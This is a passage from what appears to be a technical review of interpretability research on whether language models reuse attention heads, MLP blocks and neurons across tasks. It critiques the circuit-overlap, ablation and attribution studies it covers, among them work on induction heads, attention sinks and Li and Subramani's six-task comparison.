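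Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron output in either one. The repeat circuit alone got 6% of echo tasks right and the reverse circuit none, but their union got 78%. The union of swap and reverse got 33% of shift tasks right, compared with 7% and 0% for the two circuits separately. A union is larger than either circuit and so closer to the full model, which gets 99.9% of echo tasks right. A fair test would therefore compare the union with a circuit enlarged by random neurons. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the union of swap and reverse scored 45% on the reverse task, while the smaller reverse circuit scored 96%.

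### From shared heads to a shared algorithm

Results from larger versions of GPT-2 suggest that tasks can share an algorithm without sharing heads. Merullo and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in the indirect object task and compared them with the top ten for Colored Objects. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But on Colored Objects, four of GPT-2 XL's ten indirect object heads still acted as mover heads, and one acted as a negative mover. The researchers suggest that larger models have more alternative paths, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same ones. The comparison covered only the last step of each circuit, but it is still a reason to treat the 78% overlap as a result about GPT-2 Medium rather than about language models in general.

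Tasks can also share heads because their prompts have a similar form. Head 0.1, which is in all three of Lan and colleagues' sequence circuits, is a duplicate-token head in the indirect object circuit. In the sequence tasks, it probably responds to the prompts' repeated wording, such as "born in", which was the same for all three tasks, rather than to the sequences. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its experiments. Both of its tasks require a yes or no answer, so the heads they share might combine evidence or might only help to produce the answer.

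The indirect object and Colored Objects tasks both end by copying a word from earlier in the text, which would explain why they share mover heads even if their earlier steps had differed. Merullo and colleagues found some support for this when they traced how GPT-2 Medium names the capital of a country. Four of the seven heads that produced the answer were mover heads from the circuits for the other two tasks, although most of the earlier processing happened in MLP blocks.

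The choice of tasks further limits the conclusion. Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as the indirect object task. Lan and colleagues chose sequences that all map onto the numbers 1 to 12, and when they looked at decreasing sequences and the alphabet, they found more differences than similarities. Mondorf and colleagues studied a model trained only on string editing. These studies show that models reuse components within a family of similar tasks, not that a shared core serves the whole network. Merullo and colleagues also identified 18 components for a task that asks for a year later than a given one, and only 3 of them were in the indirect object circuit.

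## Attention heads that serve many inputs and tasks

Some attention heads perform operations that could help with almost any text, such as continuing a phrase that has occurred before, so they are good candidates for components shared by unrelated tasks. Ablation experiments show that models depend heavily on several kinds of these heads. But no kind is needed for every task, and at least one of the most widely needed heads may supply little more than a constant.

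### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. If each word is a single token, the text has the form A B … A. Two heads in different layers work together to predict B, "Lovelace".

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at B now also encodes that A came before it.
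2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that came after an A. Its query matches the information that the previous-token head left at B.
3. The induction head copies B from that position and raises its logit, so the model predicts "Lovelace".

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. The induction head also does some integration, because where it attends depends on both the current token and what the previous-token head wrote. Like the mover heads, though, it combines only a few sources.

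Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. They proposed that such heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more context, which they measured as the difference in prediction error between the 500th and the 50th token.

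Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Induction heads formed early in training, in the same short period when in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the researchers describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as only correlational.

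Later ablations confirm that models need induction heads to learn a pattern of tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

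### Function-vector heads

In-context learning can also mean learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a model should continue with "short", which it cannot copy because the word does not appear earlier in the text. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether this ability depends on induction heads or on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

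To find function-vector heads, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", and inserted the head's average output into the shuffled prompt. The head's score is

(probability of the right answer with the average inserted) − (probability without it)

averaged over tasks. A high score suggests that the head's output depends on how the questions and answers pair up, which would be a form of integration. But the score cannot show whether the head works out the pairing itself or passes on what earlier heads have found.

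The top 2% of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2% of induction heads in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The two properties are still correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Because removing induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations while leaving the top heads of the other kind in place.

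With this control, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy on example-based tasks about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. The researchers chose the heads using 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, so this is good evidence that the same heads serve many tasks. But all the tasks present a list of solved examples, and the heads might matter much less in prompts without any.

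The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, prediction late in a long text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that removing function-vector heads harmed example-based learning more than removing induction heads did in all three models tested, while the damage from removing induction heads grew with the length of the preceding text. Much of the disagreement about which heads drive in-context learning therefore comes from using the term for both learning from examples and prediction late in a long text.

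Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads began as induction heads and became function-vector heads later in training, while none changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Function-vector heads supply only part of what a task needs. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) transferred head outputs from one translation prompt to another. Transferring the outputs of function-vector heads could change the language of the answer, while transferring those of a separate group, the concept-induction heads, changed its meaning. Removing either group impaired translation. The model must combine the two contributions, but the result does not show that either group does the combining. A single function can also be spread over several heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose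 examples teach the model to add one to every sum, and found that each head involved supplied a different piece of the "+1" operation.

### Copying common and rare words

Function-vector heads recur across tasks. A narrower test keeps the task fixed and changes only the words. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with five Pythia models, whose training data is public. Each input was five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target word next. In four conditions, all the words in an input came from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to common across the conditions. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

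Each circuit was found by removing edges one at a time, as long as the removal hardly changed the model's output. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap in edges of 0.37, far above the chance level of about 0.014. Two searches within the same band gave an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words came from the search itself.

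The table below shows how accurate the models were with only the core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, and which types of head were likely to be in it. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of being in the core are five times as high for that type of head as for other heads. An infinite ratio means that every head of that type is in the core.

| Pythia model | Accuracy of full circuit | Accuracy of core alone | Odds ratio, previous-token heads | Odds ratio, induction heads | Odds ratio, heads attending to the first token |
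|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 30% | infinite | infinite* | 0.10 |
| 160M | 92% | 62% | 5.5 | infinite* | 0.21 |
| 410M | 96% | 51% | 3.7 | 10.3 | 0.38 |
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 14.4 | infinite | 0.28 |
| 1.4B | 88% | 12% | 11.6 | infinite | 0.17 |

*Not statistically significant.

The core alone keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest, mostly because an edge must appear in all five conditions to be included. When Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept edges found in three or four conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. When several routes are interchangeable, a search may keep a different one in each run, so this requirement can exclude a connection that the model normally uses.

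The edges found in only one condition were not specialised for particular words either. In the largest model, adding them to the core raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where the search had found them and by 73 points on the other bands. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

These experiments are good evidence that a model copies rare and common words in the same way. They are weaker evidence that different tasks share heads. Copying a repeated sequence requires previous-token and induction heads, so these heads would appear in the core of this task even if no other task used them.

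### Heads in the first two layers that many tasks need

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that particular abilities depend on in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They set random groups of heads to zero, rather than testing each head separately, and measured the model's accuracy each time. They then used regression to estimate each head's contribution, assuming that only a few heads matter much and that their effects roughly add up.

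Most of the heads Bair and colleagues found were specialised. Removing the top five heads for mathematics from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on a set of maths word problems by about 41 points, but lowered its score on general benchmarks by only one point. A few heads were identified for several abilities, and Bair and colleagues call these universal heads. They found them in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, they are heads 0.22, 0.23 and 1.23. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing a single head.

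| Model and head | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

An 81-point loss is remarkable for removing just one of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads. Without head 1.29, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems. On one set of programming problems, it wrote the same function for testing prime numbers whatever the question was. "Universal" is too strong, though, because removing this head left swearing and rhyming intact. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the head called universal improved both.

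The broad damage from setting head 0.31 to zero may come from losing a nearly constant vector, rather than from losing a head that integrates information for the whole network. Bair and colleagues found that the head attends almost entirely to the marker that Llama models place at the start of every text. This marker's vector is always the same in the first layer, so a head that reads only the marker adds nearly the same vector at every position, whatever the text. If this explanation is right, replacing the head's output with its average should do much less harm than setting it to zero, because the average keeps the constant vector in place.

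Bair and colleagues suggest that the head may help create an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention although it has little meaning of its own. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something. If it attends to a sink, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without a sink, heads that should be inactive would mix irrelevant information into every position. This could harm any task, even though the sink itself doesn't combine any information.

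*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for this role. One head in Google's Gemma 7B attends strongly to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start. The vector it reads from the marker is the smallest available, so the head has almost no effect most of the time. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the vectors at other positions much more. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of the heads form strong attention sinks.

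The sink also forms in the same layers as the universal heads. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how it forms in Llama models. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's attention output contains nothing from other tokens. The MLP blocks of the first two layers amplify this output into a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text, which lets later heads find the first token reliably. This is indirect support for the suggestion about head 0.31. A direct test would be to remove the head and check whether later layers still attend to the first token. The explanation may not apply to heads 1.29 and 1.31, which do the most damage when removed.

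*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token can pass information to every later position but receives none from them. It would therefore rank highly on a count of outgoing connections without integrating any information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on models that also process images, which argues that attention sinks encode global information and are not inert. The first token of an ordinary language model has no access to the text that follows, so any global information it encodes cannot be about that text.

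The heads that attend to a sink (sink heads) are distinct from the parts that create it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that sink heads were underrepresented in the core of their copying circuits. Removing all of these heads' edges from the circuits lowered accuracy from 90% to 22% in the 160-million-parameter model, but only from 96% to 77% in the 410-million-parameter one. Removing the same number of random edges lowered accuracy to 1% and 3%, respectively. Work reviewed in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that many sink heads are redundant, although deleting the marker itself can badly degrade a model that relies on it.

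### Heads that copy a distracting answer

Some shared heads make errors more likely. Given the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model is more likely to answer "Tokyo" than it would be without the first sentence. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. Niu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the heads responsible largely differ between relations, such as countries and their capitals or objects and their parts.

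Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 19 relations, including countries and their capitals, professions and their workplaces, and sports and their equipment. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the right answer. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations.

On average, 33 of the 80 heads from the mixed search also appeared in a given single-relation set (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.26), compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 appeared in at least one single-relation set, but about 63 would appear at least once in 19 random sets of 80 heads.

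Removing the heads gives stronger evidence. Zheng and Shi measured the logit difference between the right answer and the distractor. Suppose the distracting sentence lowers this difference from 4 to 1. If removing some heads raises it back to 4, the recovery is 1, and if it rises to 5.5, the recovery is 1.5. Average recoveries for sets of 80 heads were as follows.

| Heads removed | Recovery |
|---|---|
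| From the mixed search | 1.46 |
| From the search on the relation tested | 1.40 |
| Those found most often in single-relation searches | 1.35 |
| From a search on similar relations, excluding heads from the mixed search | 0.96 |
| Those rarely found in single-relation searches | 0.08 |

Most of the effect comes from the heads that many searches found, while those that few searches found contribute almost nothing. Randomly chosen heads had no positive effect, even when they came from the same layers. But each set of heads still worked best on the relation it was found for, and better on similar relations than on dissimilar ones. The main experiments gave comparable results in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

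These heads are a shared core only in a limited sense. They recur across relations as different as capitals and sports equipment, but every prompt has the same form, a parallel statement followed by the question. After Zheng and Shi removed the 80 heads found in the mixed search, the model completed facts almost as well as before when the prompt had no distractor, and it showed no notable loss on simple translation and spelling tasks. If these heads were a connective core, removing them should have impaired most of what the model does.

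### A head can have the right pattern and not matter

Many studies identify induction heads, mover heads and similar types by where they attend, but an attention pattern only shows where a head reads from. The head may write nothing useful, or later components may not use what it writes. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, examined how often this happens in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. For each of four tasks, Xu selected heads by their attention pattern, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

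Removing heads that matched the same pattern had very different effects in different models. On the sentences about Mary and John, removing the five heads that most resembled mover heads lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 18 points, compared with 0.5 for random heads. In Pythia, removing the corresponding five heads raised accuracy by 7 points. The heads attended to the right name, but earlier layers had apparently already determined the answer. Removing induction heads changed accuracy on this task by no more than 3 points in any of the three models, although induction heads are part of GPT-2 small's circuit for the task.

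Some heads with the expected attention pattern interfere with the task. Xu gave the models texts that name the cities where two people live and then ask about one of them. In Pythia, removing the five heads selected for attending to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the cities. Filtering out such heads left a set of heads that were necessary for the task in Pythia. The same filter failed in OLMo, where some of the heads attending to the first token contributed to the right answer. Xu therefore recommends testing the effect of removing each head individually before assigning it a role.

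Previous-token heads are a useful test case, because so many mechanisms could build on them. Xu selected them once in each model and removed the same set on every task. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Name the indirect object | −82 | +26 |
| Give a later year | 0 | −6 |
| Continue a sequence | −28 | −58 |
| Recall where a person lives | −6 | −38 |

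In OLMoE, removing these eight heads hurt three of the four tasks more than removing the heads selected for each task did. Xu suggests that models like OLMoE, which route each token through a few of many specialised MLP networks, build other mechanisms on top of previous-token heads. This is still a hypothesis, because the study included only one such model. OLMoE's errors on the remaining task were mostly words other than the two names, so the 26-point gain there may have come from making those words less likely, without improving the choice between the names.

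The random controls mattered most in the first layer. When Xu removed five random heads from the first layer of OLMo, accuracy at continuing sequences fell by 58 points on average. Removing the five heads selected for that task, all in the same layer, lowered it by 81 points. Removing random heads therefore caused more than two thirds as large a drop as removing the selected ones. The same comparison is needed for universal heads in the first two layers before their importance can count as evidence of a special role.

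## Six unrelated tasks with largely the same components

The studies described so far mostly compared attention heads, and many compared tasks from a single family. Li and Subramani included MLP blocks and chose tasks as different as adding numbers and answering science questions. The component circuits for two tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, and removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Among individual neurons, most of the overlap disappeared. Much of the component overlap arises because models have so few MLP blocks, but in some models the overlap is well above what this explains.

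### The tasks and their circuits

Li and Subramani studied six tasks in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and in Qwen3 4B.

| Task | What the model has to do | What changes in the altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | The numbers |
| Boolean logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One word, which reverses the answer |
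| Indirect object | Complete a sentence with the right name | The two names swap roles |
| Copying colours | Read a description and choose an object's colour from options A to D | The order of the options |
| ARC Easy | Answer a multiple-choice science question | The order of the options |
| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder one | The order of the options |

The last three tasks are more closely related than their subjects suggest. Because only the order of the options changes, the attribution scores mainly reflect how the model finds the right letter and can miss the scientific knowledge behind the answer. The component circuits for the two ARC tasks overlapped by 0.76 to 0.96 under EAP-IG, more than most other pairs.

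Component circuits were much more consistent across a task's examples than neuron circuits. With the top 10% of parts kept for each example and a 50% threshold for the task circuit, median reuse under EAP-IG was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, each example's circuit has 70 components, and the Boolean logic task circuit has 62.

High reuse is weaker evidence of a stable mechanism than it seems. An example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B typically contains about 22 of the 26 MLP blocks. If each circuit's 22 blocks were chosen at random, each block would still appear in about 85% of the circuits, so all 26 would pass the threshold and reuse would exceed 90%.

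Li and Subramani also followed the small model OLMo 2 1B through training. With a 95% threshold, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%. The model was still close to chance on most of the tasks at that stage, so a model can have consistent component circuits for a task it cannot do. From about 400 billion tokens until the end of the main training phase, reuse never exceeded 26%.

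### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani tested whether the circuits matter by setting them to zero. The table shows averages over the five models. Necessity compares removing a circuit with removing random parts, and the specificity gap compares removing the circuit with removing other tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
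| Components | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The gap of 0.7 points means that the EAP-IG component circuits are not specific to their tasks. This is less surprising given how much of the model each circuit includes. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, and the other five contain between 16 and 21. Removing any of them takes out more than half of the model's MLP blocks, which would probably make it fail at almost any task.

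The RelP circuits support this explanation. In the two Gemma models, they contain at most half of the MLP blocks, and the specificity gap is about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, most of the circuits contain more than half, and the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. EAP-IG circuits limited to the top 1% of components also avoid the problem, and at that size the addition circuit is specific to addition in most models.

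The number of blocks also makes the EAP-IG necessity score hard to interpret. Each of these task circuits contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, so too few remain outside it for a random control of the same size. The addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B includes every MLP block. A necessity score of 0.56 therefore cannot show whether the model needs these particular blocks or just most of its blocks.

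Li and Subramani repeated the removals, this time replacing each component's output with its average over the altered inputs, calculated separately for each position. Average necessity was still 0.59 for the EAP-IG component circuits. The components must therefore carry information that varies between examples, so the damage does not come only from losing constant vectors, which was the concern about some of the universal heads.

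### How much of the overlap comes from the MLP blocks

The paper's appendix lists enough counts to work out how many heads and MLP blocks each task circuit contains. The table compares the overlap in each model with two chance levels, one for random components of any type and one for random circuits with the same numbers of heads and blocks. The overlaps are calculated from average counts, so they differ slightly from the averages Li and Subramani report.

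| Model | MLP blocks in each task circuit | Overlap between tasks | Chance, any type | Chance, same types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 19–24 of 26 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 21–24 of 26 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16–28 of 28 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17–28 of 28 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28–35 of 36 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

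The Gemma models raise the average overlap to 0.56, but they are the weakest evidence for a shared core because their circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks and overlap only slightly more than random circuits of the same composition. The overlaps in Llama and Qwen are lower but more informative, because they are about twice the overlap between random circuits of the same composition.

Heads contribute to this excess. The addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains every MLP block, so it automatically shares all the MLP blocks in each other circuit, an average of 18. It shares 26 components on average, so about eight are heads, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. Some of this overlap in heads may occur because the circuits tend to use heads from the same layers, which the calculation does not correct for.

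### The 17 components shared by all six tasks

Seventeen components of Llama 3.2 3B are in all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. If the circuits chose their blocks at random, the expected number in all six would be

28 × (m₁/28) × (m₂/28) × … × (m₆/28)

where m₁ to m₆ are the numbers of blocks in the circuits. The result depends heavily on these numbers. If every circuit had 14 blocks, they would share 0.4 on average, but if every circuit had 25, they would share 14. The actual numbers are 28 for addition, 16 for Boolean logic, 21 for the indirect object task, 20 for copying colours, 19 for ARC Easy and 16 for ARC Challenge, which gives 3.3.

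Finding 14 shared blocks is therefore well above chance and close to the maximum of 16, since two of the circuits contain only 16 blocks. EAP-IG's bias toward certain depths could explain part of this overlap. In all five models, the highest-scoring components tend to be in the early and middle layers.

The three heads shared by all six circuits are even less likely to be a coincidence. Each circuit contains between 29 and 46 of the model's 672 heads, so if the heads were chosen at random, the expected number in all six would be about 0.00002. Even if every circuit drew its heads at random from the same 100, the expected number would be only 0.3.

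Li and Subramani examined where the three heads attend from the last position of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task. The table shows the average share of attention on two parts of the text.

| Head | Marker at the start | Body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% |
| 15.18 | 14% | 74% |

Head 4.10 mostly attends to the attention sink, a marker whose vector is the same in the original and altered inputs. The head's attribution score must therefore come from information at other positions or from changes in how much it attends to the marker. Head 9.21 divides its attention, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

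Head 15.18 is the most plausible member of a core. It attends more to the body of the prompt than 99.9% of the model's heads do, and often focuses on the words that determine the answer. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in the indirect object task. It may be a general retrieval head that brings relevant words to the position where the model produces its answer. But this evidence comes only from attention patterns, and Xu's experiments showed that a head with a suitable pattern may contribute nothing to the answer. The patterns also don't show whether the head combines information from several specialised parts.

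### Removing shared and task-only components separately

An earlier version of Li and Subramani's paper, which used plain attribution patching, gives approximate results for removing the shared and task-only components separately. Removing the shared components from Llama 3.2 3B lowered accuracy on addition by 97% and on other tasks by 38%. For ARC Challenge, accuracy fell by 37% on that task and 35% on the others. The shared components are important for several tasks, but addition depends on them much more than most.

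Addition was also the exception in tests that removed the components found only in the target task's circuit. When addition was the target, accuracy fell by 83 points on addition and by 18 points on other tasks. The difference was much smaller for ARC Challenge and copying colours. Removing components found only in the other task's circuit usually did little damage and did not particularly affect the target task.

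So some components do matter mainly for addition. But in the current EAP-IG circuits, only the addition circuit includes every MLP block, and the part it doesn't share with another task contains nearly ten MLP blocks on average. If the earlier circuits were composed similarly, addition could stand out partly because this removal took out more MLP blocks than the corresponding removals for other tasks.

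The earlier version also reports that removing the shared components did much more damage than removing a random set of the same size. For a fair comparison, the random set would need to contain as many MLP blocks as the shared set. In the current circuits, addition shares about 18 MLP blocks with each of the other tasks, which leaves only ten for the control.

The size of the shared part also depends on the version. Task-only components made up 15% to 30% of each circuit in the earlier version, but they average between 39% and 54% in the current circuits for Llama 3.2 3B. At least in this model, "largely the same components" overstates how much two tasks' circuits overlap.

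### Two methods, two different cores

The circuits that Li and Subramani found for the same task with EAP-IG and RelP overlap by only 0.23 on average. Random circuits with the same numbers of heads and blocks would overlap by about 0.17 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.20 in Gemma 2 2B. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks resemble each other more than they resemble the RelP circuits for the same tasks.

EAP-IG circuits are also generally nearer the input, and RelP circuits nearer the output. The RelP circuits overlap less between tasks, by about 0.38 on average. The RelP overlap falls almost to zero if a component has to appear in the circuit of every example, while the EAP-IG overlap stays fairly stable in most of the models. The 17-component core is therefore a result about EAP-IG circuits in one model, and RelP might identify a different core or none.

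Neither method is clearly right. The RelP component circuits had a necessity of only 0.11, so removing them did little more damage than removing random components. Removing the EAP-IG circuits did more damage, but there was no fair control, so the extra damage could come from the number of MLP blocks they contain.

MLP blocks may be prominent partly because of their size. A block contains thousands of neurons, whereas a layer's attention is divided among several heads that are scored separately. In the earlier version, Li and Subramani acknowledged that gradient-based scores may favour components with large activations, which could inflate the overlap. They argued that the shared components are not just artefacts of the scoring, because removing them does damage. That is a good argument for their importance, but smaller units might still rank differently.

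### The same blocks but different neurons

In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has 24 components and shares about 20 of them with the average circuit for another task. The neuron circuit for addition has 851 neurons and shares only about 25, compared with about nine expected by chance. In all five models, neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two ARC tasks, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

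The removal results are consistent with this. The specificity gap is 29.4 points, which means that a task usually depends much more on its own neurons than on another task's. The gap falls to 18.1 points when each example's circuit is expanded to the top 30% of neurons.

Neurons are a reasonable unit for this comparison because circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference. Researchers had often assumed that neuron circuits would be much larger. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in a block's output vector instead of its neurons, which made circuits about 100 times larger.

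Li and Subramani checked their results with features in Gemma 2 2B. They used 26 sparse autoencoders, one for the residual stream after each layer, with 425,984 features in total. The feature circuits were much closer to the neuron circuits than to the component circuits.

| Average in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in a task circuit | 2,242 | 226 |
| Reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
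| Specificity gap, as % of original accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Most of the difference in reuse comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. The feature circuits are smaller partly because of the selection rule. Only features whose activity differed between the original and altered inputs received a score, so the top 10% for an example was roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, compared with nearly 24,000 neurons. The features also miss part of what the model computes. In layer 22, they left 53% of the variance in the residual stream unexplained, and the experiment kept this remainder unchanged.

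The indirect object task shows that the features shared by many examples may not include the ones that produce the answer. Removing the 256 features in its task circuit left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani removed the top 10% of features for each example, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the template's wording, while the features that determine the name vary between examples. A core of parts found in every example could likewise represent only what the examples' formats have in common.

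Li and Subramani studied only models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. Larger models might have room for circuits that are both consistent across examples and specific to a task, and longer problems might require circuits to share components in different ways. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues extended the neuron comparison to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with those from altered inputs.

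On average, 12.9% of the neurons overlapped between tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Removing a task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in its domain but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Neuron specificity thus persists in much larger models. The overlap between domains is still about 60 times the 0.05% expected by chance, so some neurons may serve several domains. Han and colleagues did not compare whole components, and their tasks required only short answers.

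If MLP blocks formed a core because they did the same work in every task, the same neurons should recur across tasks. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons recurred less than attention channels. It ranked both by how consistently each contributed to the output of its own layer on mathematics, code and ordinary text. The selected attention channels overlapped by 0.264 across the three domains, compared with 0.085 for MLP neurons. But the ranking did not measure how much a neuron affected the model's answer, so it is only indirect evidence about circuits.

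Tasks that follow a similar procedure can also use partly different neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six instruction-following tasks and found a similar sequence of stages in each, but no universal set of heads or neurons. Restoring 2,000 neurons found for one task usually helped that task most and had weaker effects on the others.

### Why the component circuits overlap

Li and Subramani suggest three explanations for the overlap, which could all be partly right: the MLP blocks do general work that every task needs, each component contains unrelated mechanisms for different tasks, or the model reuses the same mechanism across tasks.

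General work could include retrieving stored knowledge or turning tokens into a form that later layers can use. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small may be an example. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call it an "extended embedding" because it mainly adds to the initial representation of each token. Such a block would matter for most tasks without combining the results of specialised parts. This explanation fits the fact that many high-scoring components are in early layers, but it doesn't explain why the important neurons within the blocks differ so much between tasks. To account for this, the general work would have to use different neurons for different content, such as numbers and names.

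The second explanation draws on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this with small networks trained to output the absolute value of each input. Without sharing, each input needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. When inputs were usually zero, the networks learned to handle more inputs than this would allow by using the same neurons for several of them. Inputs that share a neuron can interfere with each other, but this rarely matters if they are seldom active together.

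The same principle can apply to more complex computations. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how one layer can detect whether both members of any pair of features are present, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs (4,950 for 100 features). One MLP block could therefore contain many unrelated mechanisms. There is less evidence that training produces such mechanisms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that this evidence comes from small models whose solutions depend on their architecture and training objective.

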